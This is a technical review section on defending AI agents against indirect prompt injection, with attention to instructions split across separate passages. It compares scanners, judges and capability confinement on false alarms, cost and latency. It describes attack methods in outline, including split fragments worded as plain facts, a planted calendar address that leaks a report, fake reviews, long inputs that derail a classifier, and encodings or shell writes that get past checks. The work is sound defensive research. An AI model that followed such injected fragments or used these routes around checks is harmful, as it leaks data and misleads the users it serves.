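### Judges and the text they read

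A general-purpose model used as a judge can compare a tool output with the user's request and reason about how separate passages fit together, which a small classifier is not trained to do. Liu gave two such judges the user's request along with the tool output. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections, fewer than the best dedicated scanners.

Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, raised its AUC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at 1% false positives from 20.1% to 9.0%. Having the relevant context in the same pass is evidently not enough if the scanner can't use it well.

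Judges also miss some kinds of injection. On BIPIA, the 7-billion-parameter judge caught 69% of one type of code attack but only 1% of the injections related to the user's task. Sheltron caught 87% of the task-related injections. Liu had told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people and didn't try other wordings, so the prompt may explain part of the gap. The email in the invoice example would be hard for such a judge to catch, because it looks like an ordinary request and concerns the user's task.

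A judge is a language model, so the text it checks can disrupt it. *LongGuard* tested the classifier YuFeng-XGuard on prompts that contained a long series of harmful example exchanges. The examples diverted the classifier from its task, and in 88.1% of cases it returned no valid verdict. It caught 10.6% of the attacks when it scanned the prompts whole, and all of them when the prompts were split into chunks. The prompts came from an attack on chat models, not on classifiers. An application that blocks text whenever the verdict is invalid would have stopped most of them, but an attacker who targets the judge would try to get a valid verdict of "safe".

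The secret-key test that PromptLocate uses exploits a model's tendency to follow injected text. Liu and colleagues tried two detectors of this kind on whole long documents. Known-answer detection, which gives the test to an ordinary language model, flagged every document, harmless or not. DataSentinel, which uses a model trained for the test, flagged between 54% and 100% of the harmless ones. Perhaps thousands of tokens of ordinary text are enough to stop these models from repeating the key.

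Even so, a separate check can stop attacks that the same model would otherwise follow. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested models both as detectors and as agents carrying out a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it flagged the same injection as a detector. It missed the other 26% in both roles, so a judge built on a different model might be more useful than a second copy of the agent's model.

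### Evidence about divided instructions

The long-text results from *LongGuard*, the Gemini probes, AgentWatcher and Liu and colleagues all come from tests where the harmful request or injection was in one piece. They show how well a scanner finds one harmful passage in harmless text, but not whether it can combine several passages. The main experiments on divided instructions did not test scanners that read the whole context at once. Zhou and colleagues tested scanners that score fixed segments separately, and Lee and colleagues used no scanner.

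Gemini 3 Pro's success with the scattered prompts from Zhou and colleagues suggests that a large judge that reads the whole context could recover a divided instruction. They reported no comparable test on harmless long texts, so the result gives no false-positive rate.

Recovering the instruction may not be enough. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-20b often recovered it without recognising the harm. A judge has an advantage because its only task is to look for an attack, but the parts may not look like commands. Lee and colleagues illustrate how their search can turn the halves of a command into plain statements of fact. A judge that receives both statements would still have to work out what action they imply and notice that the user never asked for it.

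The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues partly tests detection of intent that builds up over time. Its synthetic conversations began innocently and became openly malicious over several turns. The rolling-average probe missed 26.3% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 20.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.5%. An instruction divided across turns could be harder to detect, because no single turn would need to be openly malicious.

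A direct test would run a whole-context scanner on two versions of the same long documents, one with each injection whole and the other with the same injection divided. It would also need harmless documents matched for length and formatting, since Kale and Vishwanath found that a detector can score well using those features alone.

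## What do these countermeasures cost in false alarms, time and money?

False alarms are usually the biggest drawback of scanning long text thoroughly. Each extra window is another chance to flag something harmless, so a threshold that works on short messages can block most long documents. A typical page takes little time or computation to scan, and service fees are modest. The longest inputs can take minutes if the application scans the pieces one after another.

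### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags a share a of harmless windows, and the application blocks a text if any window reaches the threshold. A harmless text of n windows then passes only if every window passes. If the windows are independent:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)^n

At a false-alarm rate of a = 1% per chunk, the 10,000-token page has an 18% chance of a false alarm when split into 20 separate chunks and a 32% chance when split into 39 half-overlapping windows.

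The 32% estimate is too high, because overlapping windows aren't independent. Nearly every token falls in two windows, so a phrase that causes a false alarm in one will often cause another in its neighbour. The second alarm makes no difference, since the application has already blocked the page. The 39 windows include the original 20, so the true figure should lie between 18% and 32%. Errors can also be correlated across windows that don't overlap. For example, a scanner trained on prose may wrongly flag every window on a page of source code.

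*Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the same formula and measures false alarms on harmless emails cut to different lengths. Its detector uses 15-word windows, so it splits a text into far more windows than a 512-token scanner does. The last column below applies the formula to a per-window false-alarm rate of about 3.3%, the rate implied by the shortest emails.

| Words | Windows | Harmless emails flagged | Formula |
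|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | – |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 80% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 100% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula's, as expected if neighbouring windows raise alarms together. The size of the gap is approximate because the 6.4% comes from only 32 false alarms among 500 emails. Correlation only slowed the rise in false alarms, and the detector still flagged every harmless email of 2,000 words.

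### Setting the threshold on whole inputs

A developer can invert the formula to find the rate that each window may have:

a = 1 − (1 − target)^(1/n)

To keep false alarms at 1% of harmless texts split into 20 windows, the scanner can flag only 0.05% of harmless windows, or one in 2,000. This calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless windows.

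Setting the threshold on whole inputs is simpler. The developer runs the complete scan on harmless documents from the application, records the highest window score in each, and picks the threshold that only 1% of the documents exceed. These scores already reflect any correlation between windows. The threshold will be higher than one set on single windows, so the scanner will miss more injections.

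Such a threshold keeps its false-positive rate only on documents about as long as those used to set it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* set one for a 5% false-positive rate on company emails, which typically had 38 windows. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of other emails from the same company, 46.0% of Wikipedia articles (193 windows) and 83.9% of long government reports (1,335 windows). When the researchers cut every document to 100 words and reset the threshold on the emails, the false-positive rates ranged only from 3.6% to 8.5%.

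They attribute the difference to the number of windows rather than the subject matter. This probably explains most of it, but the per-window rate on the emails would give only 26% for the Wikipedia articles. The type of text, or a few unusually long articles, must account for the rest. A developer therefore needs separate thresholds for different text lengths, calibrated on the kind of text the application receives.

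### False alarms in an agent's tasks

False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task. Liu counted an AgentDojo task as blocked if the scanner flagged any of its harmless outputs. The 97 tasks had 339 such outputs, or about 3.5 per task, and the formula column below uses that average. The last two columns show detection at a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline.

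| Scanner | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Formula | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
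| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The formula fits ProtectAI v2 well. It also matches the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, but this is weak evidence for the formula because that model raised only two false alarms, and two alarms in different tasks always block two of the 97 tasks. PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 blocked fewer tasks than the formula predicts, which suggests that their alarms clustered in the same tasks. Part of the shortfall comes from using an average, since a task with many outputs can trigger several alarms but be blocked only once.

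Long outputs would cause many more false alarms. If a task's outputs, 3.5 on average, were each as long as the example page, the scanner would process about 70 chunks per task. At a 1% false alarm rate per chunk, it would block about half of all harmless tasks.

A scanner's false alarm rate on ordinary prose doesn't reliably predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails in Liu's test, but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. But the rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a team can get a useful indication of its false alarm rate by replaying its agent's own harmless tool calls.

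Reformatting the text can reduce false alarms and takes almost no extra time or money. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name. In a related set of outputs, removing those names lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its detection rate about the same. But PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections when Liu raised the threshold to limit false alarms to 1%.

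The detection figures are optimistic for two reasons. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, each in one piece, so the figures don't measure detection of divided instructions or of attackers who adapt to a scanner. Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test. AgentDojo had 585 of these, so about six outputs determined each of its thresholds. One language model that Liu used as a judge had a detection rate of 55.3%, but a few high-scoring harmless outputs made this result so unstable that its 95% interval ran from 26.6% to 75.2%.

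### False alarms on long documents and web pages

Prompt Guard 2 raised few false alarms on tool outputs but many on long documents. Liu and colleagues found that it flagged 46% of harmless real code reviews, 49% of résumés, 68% of academic papers and all of the email threads. The number of windows in each document can't explain these rates alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.6% per window, a paper would need about 190 windows, or nearly 100,000 tokens, to have a 68% chance of being flagged, and the benchmark's inputs are at most tens of thousands of tokens long. Prompt Guard 2 must flag this kind of text more readily than short tool outputs.

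Scanning each page whole stops false alarms from accumulating within a page, but they still accumulate across pages. *BrowseSafe++* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of any frontier model used as a detector, at 3.77% to 4.84% depending on how the researchers presented the web page. At those rates, an agent that opened ten harmless pages would have a 32% to 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the pages were independent. A small detector trained for the task, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a false-positive rate of 1.35% to 7.40%, which would give a 13% to 54% chance over the same ten pages.

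### Computation

Splitting the page into 512-token windows cuts the number of token pairs from 100 million to 5.2 million, or to 10.2 million if consecutive windows overlap by half. These counts treat every window as full.

These counts exaggerate the saving because attention is only part of the computation. A model also transforms each token separately, and that work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. For a plain transformer that represents each token as a vector of d numbers, a standard estimate of the multiplications in one layer is:

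work = tokens processed × (12 × d² + 2 × d × window length)

The first term in the brackets is the separate work on each token and the second is attention. With d = 768, as in BERT's smaller version, the estimate gives:

| Arrangement | Token pairs | Tokens processed | Multiplications per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full pass | 100 million | 10,000 | 224 billion |
| Separate chunks | 5.2 million | 10,240 | 81 billion |
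| Half-overlap | 10.2 million | 19,968 | 157 billion |

The full pass therefore takes about 2.8 times as much computation as separate chunks, although it involves 19 times as many token pairs. It takes only 1.4 times as much as half-overlapping windows, which process almost every token twice. In practice, a whole-context scanner usually costs more because it is a much larger model, and the number of parameters then affects the cost more than the length of the pass does.

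In some newer models, attention work depends less on text length. The guard by Lenin and colleagues uses full attention in only six of its 24 layers, and the other eighteen keep a fixed-size summary. Operation counts also don't reflect how efficiently a chip processes many inputs at once. When that guard scored one new token in each of 64 responses at once, the step took 23.7 milliseconds, compared with 22.2 for a single response. Batching 512-token windows would probably improve efficiency less, because one window already gives the chip far more work than one token does.

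### Price

Hosted scanning services charge by the amount of text, so overlap raises the bill directly. According to Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*, Azure counts one text record for every 1,000 characters or part of it, so 7,500 characters count as eight records. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's documentation uses a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records. At that price, and at four characters per token, the example page costs:

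| How the application sends the page | Calls | Records | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-character chunks | 4 | 40 | $0.015 |
| 10,000-character chunks, half-overlap | 7 | 70 | $0.027 |
| 512-token chunks | 20 | 59 | $0.022 |
| 512-token chunks, half-overlap | 39 | 116 | $0.044 |

Short chunks cost more partly because Microsoft rounds each one up to a whole number of records. A 512-token chunk has about 2,048 characters, so Microsoft bills it as three records. Chunks of 500 tokens would fit in two records each and bring the total back to 40 records.

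Reading the page with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.08 at Anthropic's price, and scanning it in four chunks adds about a fifth to that. Reading it with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $0.001, and the scan costs fifteen times as much. Scanning the page with the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model costs $0.0003 at Groq's price, or about $0.0006 with chunks that overlap by half, so a developer who hosts or rents a small classifier can easily afford overlap.

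LiteLLM stops at the first flagged chunk, but this saves little because most traffic is harmless and the gateway must send every chunk of a harmless text.

### Waiting time

A small scanner typically takes about 10 milliseconds to check a short text, and rarely much longer. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), 95% of scans of retrieved passages finished within 16.2 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

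Larger guards are slower, though the delay may be hard to notice in a long agent task. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens per check, which takes 600 milliseconds. It ran 4.22 checks per AgentDojo task, adding 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total time. A user waiting for a chat reply would notice that delay much more.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a faster design that Uber runs in production. It screens users' messages to Uber's agents and the agents' replies, and 90% of checks had to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet that target consistently because of network and serving delays. Uber instead uses its own hardware to run a model with 30 billion parameters, only about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The model writes a single token, "allow" or "block".

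In tests on one chip, 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. But each check contained little new text, because about 93% of the input was a fixed set of instructions whose processing the system could reuse. A 10,000-token web page would give the model far more new text to process.

### How long inputs become a bottleneck

The delay for a long text depends on how many pieces the application scans at once. API7's gateway sends its 10,000-character chunks to Azure one after another. If each call took 200 milliseconds, the example page would take 0.8 seconds, but a million-token document would need 400 calls and take 80 seconds.

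API7 applies its time limit, 3 seconds in the sample configuration, to each call and not to the whole scan. A scan of the million-token document could therefore run for almost 20 minutes without any call timing out. If a call does time out, the gateway blocks the request by default, and the user may already have waited several minutes.

TrueFoundry scans up to ten chunks at a time by default, so the total is roughly:

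time = ceil(number of chunks / 10) × time per call

The example page needs five 9,500-character chunks, which fit in one round. The million-token document needs at least 422 chunks and 43 rounds, which take about 9 seconds at 200 milliseconds per call.

Sending all the calls at once would be faster still, but TrueFoundry limits how many run together so that one huge request can't use up the Azure rate limit it shares with other requests. Microsoft listed this limit as 1,000 calls per 10 seconds in its 2024 preview. A million-token document needs about 422 calls in 9 seconds, which fits, but three scanned together would need about 1,266. Azure would then reject some calls, including those for other users' short messages.

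The same thing happens on a developer's own hardware. Suppose that out of every 100 inputs, 98 need one window each and two need 100 each. The two long inputs account for 200 of the 298 windows, or about two thirds of the work, and short messages wait behind them. An attacker could slow the service for everyone by submitting very long texts, even if the scanner catches every injection in them.

Uber avoids this by refusing long inputs before they reach the chip. Pal and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens, including the fixed instructions, and report that 2.1% of production traffic exceeds it. The limit keeps the rest fast, but the application still has to handle the refused messages, which haven't been scanned. A developer who can't refuse long documents could put them in a separate queue, so that only the people who submit them have to wait.

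## Which safeguards work without recognising the parts?

Restricting what an agent can do is the most dependable protection against an instruction split across passages. An instruction to send, pay or delete has no effect until the agent calls a tool, and an application can check that call without knowing which passages led to it. Restricting what the model reads also helps, but it usually lets some fragments through. Neither approach reliably stops the model from giving a false answer, which needs no tool call.

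### Passing on only what the scanner has read

An application can eliminate the truncation gap by failing closed, which here means giving the protected model only text that the scanner has scored. If the scanner reads only the first 512 tokens of the 10,000-token page, the model gets only those 512 tokens, so an instruction at token 6,000 never reaches it.

The developer has to shorten the text once and send the same string to the scanner and the model. If each truncates the text separately, a difference between their tokenizers can leave some text that only the model processes.

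With a short window, this rule withholds 95% of the page from the model, including any reviews near the end that the user asked about. With a limit of 65,536 tokens, the model receives the whole page, but only about a third of a 200,000-token report.

Splitting the page into chunks restores the lost context, but the rule then doesn't protect against a divided instruction, because it doesn't require the scanner to score the parts together.

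The rule would cover combinations of parts only if the model's entire context fitted into one scanner window. Limiting each tool output to 512 tokens doesn't ensure this, because the agent's context also contains the earlier outputs.

### Limiting the length of the input

A limit on total length forces an attacker to pack the parts closer together. If an instruction of k tokens has to fit in a text of L tokens, and the scanner reads w tokens at a time, then on average each window holds at least:

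instruction tokens per window = k × w / L

A 512-token window would contain, on average, about 2 tokens of the 40-token instruction on the 10,000-token page and 10 in a text of 2,048 tokens. Even 10 is too few for some scanners. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed nearly every prompt that Zhou and colleagues scattered at 16 tokens per block. The 40-token instruction would reach that density only if the text were limited to 1,280 tokens.

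Moderate limits don't seem to hinder the agent much either. On the four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without filler, the attack's average success rate was 69.8% with 2,000 tokens of filler and 75.3% with 8,000. A developer who cut tool outputs from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 would therefore have prevented few of those attacks. A much shorter limit might prevent more, since the attack never worked without filler, but it would also remove most of a typical web page.

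### Extracting only the fields the agent needs

Tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent looking up a colleague's email address may also get the phone number, postal address and comments, and an attacker can hide an instruction in any of them. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a two-step method for removing the surplus. Before the tool runs, a language model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only matching data from the result.

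This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole text, for example to summarise an email. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second module, which gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module rejects the text or removes the passage that prompted the call.

They tested both modules together on AgentDojo. The table uses the strongest of three attacks because the paper's averages include a condition with no attack, which lowers the success rates.

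| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32b | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The number of tasks Qwen3-32b completed fell by almost half. With extraction alone it completed 63.9%, so the second module accounts for much of the drop. Yu and colleagues found that this module sometimes treated ordinary data as an instruction and deleted it.

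These attacks were all complete instructions. Whether extraction removes a fragment depends on where the attacker put it. A sentence in the comments field is dropped if the agent extracts only the email address, and a date or number field can't hold half an instruction. But extracting a free-text field keeps any fragment in it. The second module would probably let the fragment through too, because half an instruction is unlikely to make a model call a tool.

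Summaries are less predictable. A summariser asked about delivery terms should drop an unrelated sentence, but it may keep a fragment that looks like a delivery term. It also reads all the parts together, so it might combine them and give the protected model one clear instruction instead of two distant fragments. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, gives the wording for a related defence in which a model rewrites tool output as neutral, factual information. Rewriting should weaken a command, but the parts of a divided instruction can already be plain statements of fact, which a faithful rewrite would preserve.

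A developer can reduce this risk by scanning the summary as well as the original. A 300-token summary fits in one 512-token window, so if the summariser has assembled an instruction, the scanner receives the whole instruction at once. The summariser should have no tools. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a stricter arrangement called the dual-LLM pattern, in which a planner fixes the steps before any untrusted text arrives. A separate model without tools then reads that text and answers only the questions in the plan.

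### Checking the action instead of the text

A capability is permission to do a particular thing, such as read a folder or email a colleague. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection causes real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorised destination or by triggering a capability the agent was never granted. This claim is too strong, because a false answer can also do harm, but it describes most attacks on agents that use tools. Lee and colleagues, for instance, judged whether an attack had succeeded only from the tool calls, their arguments and the resulting state of the accounts.

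The application can withhold a tool altogether. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) contrasts this with guardrails that judge a call after the model has attempted it. Yu and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a language model picks the tools the user's task requires and the agent gets only those. With gpt-oss-120b, this cut the strongest attack's success rate from 26.5% to 5.7%, and the agent completed slightly more harmless tasks. With the other two models, the share of completed tasks fell by 5 and 11 percentage points. Some attacks presumably still succeeded because the user's task needed the same tool as the attacker's.

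Permissions can also change during a task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) models a monitor that revokes some tools once the agent reads untrusted content and restores them after a trusted input or in a new session. Two harmless-looking notes trigger the revocation just as a blatant override does, because the monitor responds to the text's source, not its wording. The monitor can also check arguments, for instance against a list of allowed payees. In one of the paper's cases, the plan contains a single payment but the agent makes two, first to the attacker and then for the bill. A limit of one payment would have allowed the attacker's and blocked the bill, so the payee list matters more.

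Checks on outgoing text are weaker than checks on its destination. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that looked for a secret in outgoing messages. The guard stopped every attack that sent the secret as plain text, but an encoding that had not been used in designing it got through 33% of the time. A list of allowed destinations stopped the leaks without reading the messages. An attacker could also split the secret across several messages, which would be hard for an outgoing scanner to catch for the same reason that a split instruction is hard for an incoming one.

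The check has to cover every route to the same effect. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that the access checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell. *Kairos* (2026) avoids this by isolating the whole agent and checking every effect that crosses a small set of channels. This works only if no other channel exists and the host and the monitor are trustworthy.

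### Capability confinement

Xiong, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) apply confinement to divided attacks in *Reachability-Based Capability Confinement for LLM Agents under Indirect Prompt Injection*. Lee and colleagues describe the paper as a study of observations that can cause a violation only when combined. In computer security, a reachability analysis checks whether any sequence of permitted steps can end in a forbidden state. For an agent, it checks which actions remain possible whatever the model concludes from its reading, so nobody has to identify the observations that would mislead the model.

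*Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a typical combination: an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. Each is useful by itself, but an agent that has all three can leak the database. Developers can list such combinations much more easily than they can list all the texts that might exploit them.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, enforce limits of this kind on data as it moves between tools. Each value carries a list of places where it may go. When the agent combines two values, the result may go only to places on both lists:

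allowed(result) = allowed(first value) ∩ allowed(second value)

Suppose a confidential report may go only to company email and the company drive, while text from a public web page may go anywhere. A draft that combines them may go only to company email and the drive. Later steps can remove permitted destinations but cannot add or restore any.

*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) reports that ChainCaps reduced attack success on 82 tasks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96–100% of harmless tasks, and the median delay was 0.13 milliseconds, far less than a scan takes.

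These results depend on manifests, the files that specify what each tool reads and where its output may go. When experts wrote the manifests, the system blocked every attack and completed every harmless workflow. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and completed only half of the harmless workflows.

Mistakes are more likely to matter in a large collection of tools, because an attacker needs to exploit only one. If a set of manifests blocks 89% of attacks and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* finds that this kind of calculation overstates the risk, because one author tends to repeat the same mistakes. Even so, the 89% figure makes the collection look much safer than it is.

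Other systems rest on similar assumptions. *AgentCap* (2026) guarantees that no call reaches a tool unless it satisfies the policy, but whoever writes the policy must correctly identify what each task may do and which sources may justify a sensitive argument. The guarantee also does not prevent harm from calls that the policy permits. *L3M* (2026) notes that a hijacked model can still do damage within its permissions, for instance by copying a secret key into a file it is allowed to publish.

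ChainCaps' small loss of completed tasks may not be typical. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this type can provably block unsafe actions but currently appear to reduce task completion.

### Two fragments and an outside address

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the quarterly report to its reviewers. A wiki page says that each report's calendar entry lists its reviewers. The entry for this report lists two colleagues and an address outside the company. An attacker with access to the wiki and the calendar wrote the wiki sentence and added the outside address. The agent reads both texts and proposes an email to all three recipients with the report attached.

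The scanner scores each of the two texts as it arrives. Neither contains a command, so suppose the scores are 0.01 and 0.02. Max pooling gives 0.02 and a sum gives 0.03, both far below a threshold of 0.5. Scoring both texts in one pass might not help either, because a list of reviewers is ordinary office text.

A recipient restriction stops the email. The application compares every address in the proposed call, including copied recipients, with the company's domain, and the third address fails. The result would be the same if the attacker had used ten fragments or a single blatant command. The restriction would also have to cover calendar invitations and shared links, since either could deliver the report. It would not stop an attacker who has a company account.

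Many companies send reports to outside auditors, so a strict restriction would block real work. The application could instead ask the employee to confirm any outside recipient, showing the attachment, the address and that the address came from a calendar entry. In *PerMIT* (2026), the tool runs only if the person accepts every value that needs approval, and it receives exactly the values shown. The agent therefore can't change the address after the employee agrees.

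An employee who knows the reviewers may well notice an unfamiliar address. But the employee might approve it if it appears to belong to the company's auditor, and will probably pay less attention to the twentieth request of the day than to the first. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) covers the case of a fully compromised model that floods the user with approval requests. A developer can keep requests rare by automatically allowing colleagues as recipients, asking for approval only for known outside contacts, and blocking everyone else.

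### Harm without a forbidden action

Checks on actions are weaker when the user requested the action, as in the invoice conversation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their defence. If a planted contact record gives a false email address for a doctor, extraction keeps the address because it has the right format, and the payment goes to the attacker without any unauthorised tool call.

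Tracking where each value came from can help. *PROVISO* (2026) lets outside text supply values but not change the objective. In its example, outside text supports the amount of a transfer, but no trusted source has authorised the recipient, so the system should refuse the transfer. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, likewise argue that a document shouldn't have the same authority as the user to choose a destination. In the invoice example, this would block the attacker's account number, but it would also block a genuine change of bank details until someone confirmed it with the supplier.

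These checks can't stop an attack that only makes the assistant give a misleading answer. Suppose a shopper asks for the safest kettle. One planted review says that only kettles with a certain mark passed a new safety test, and another says that only one model has the mark. Both claims are false. The assistant combines them and recommends that model, and the shopper buys it. The assistant sent no email and made no payment, so there was no recipient to restrict or tool call to confirm.

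*On Task, Off Track* (2026) counts an incorrect answer as a possible violation, alongside leaked data and unauthorised actions. A benchmark that measures success only by tool calls and account changes would miss the kettle case. If the assistant cited the reviews behind its recommendation, the shopper could at least see that the safety claim came from two anonymous customers.
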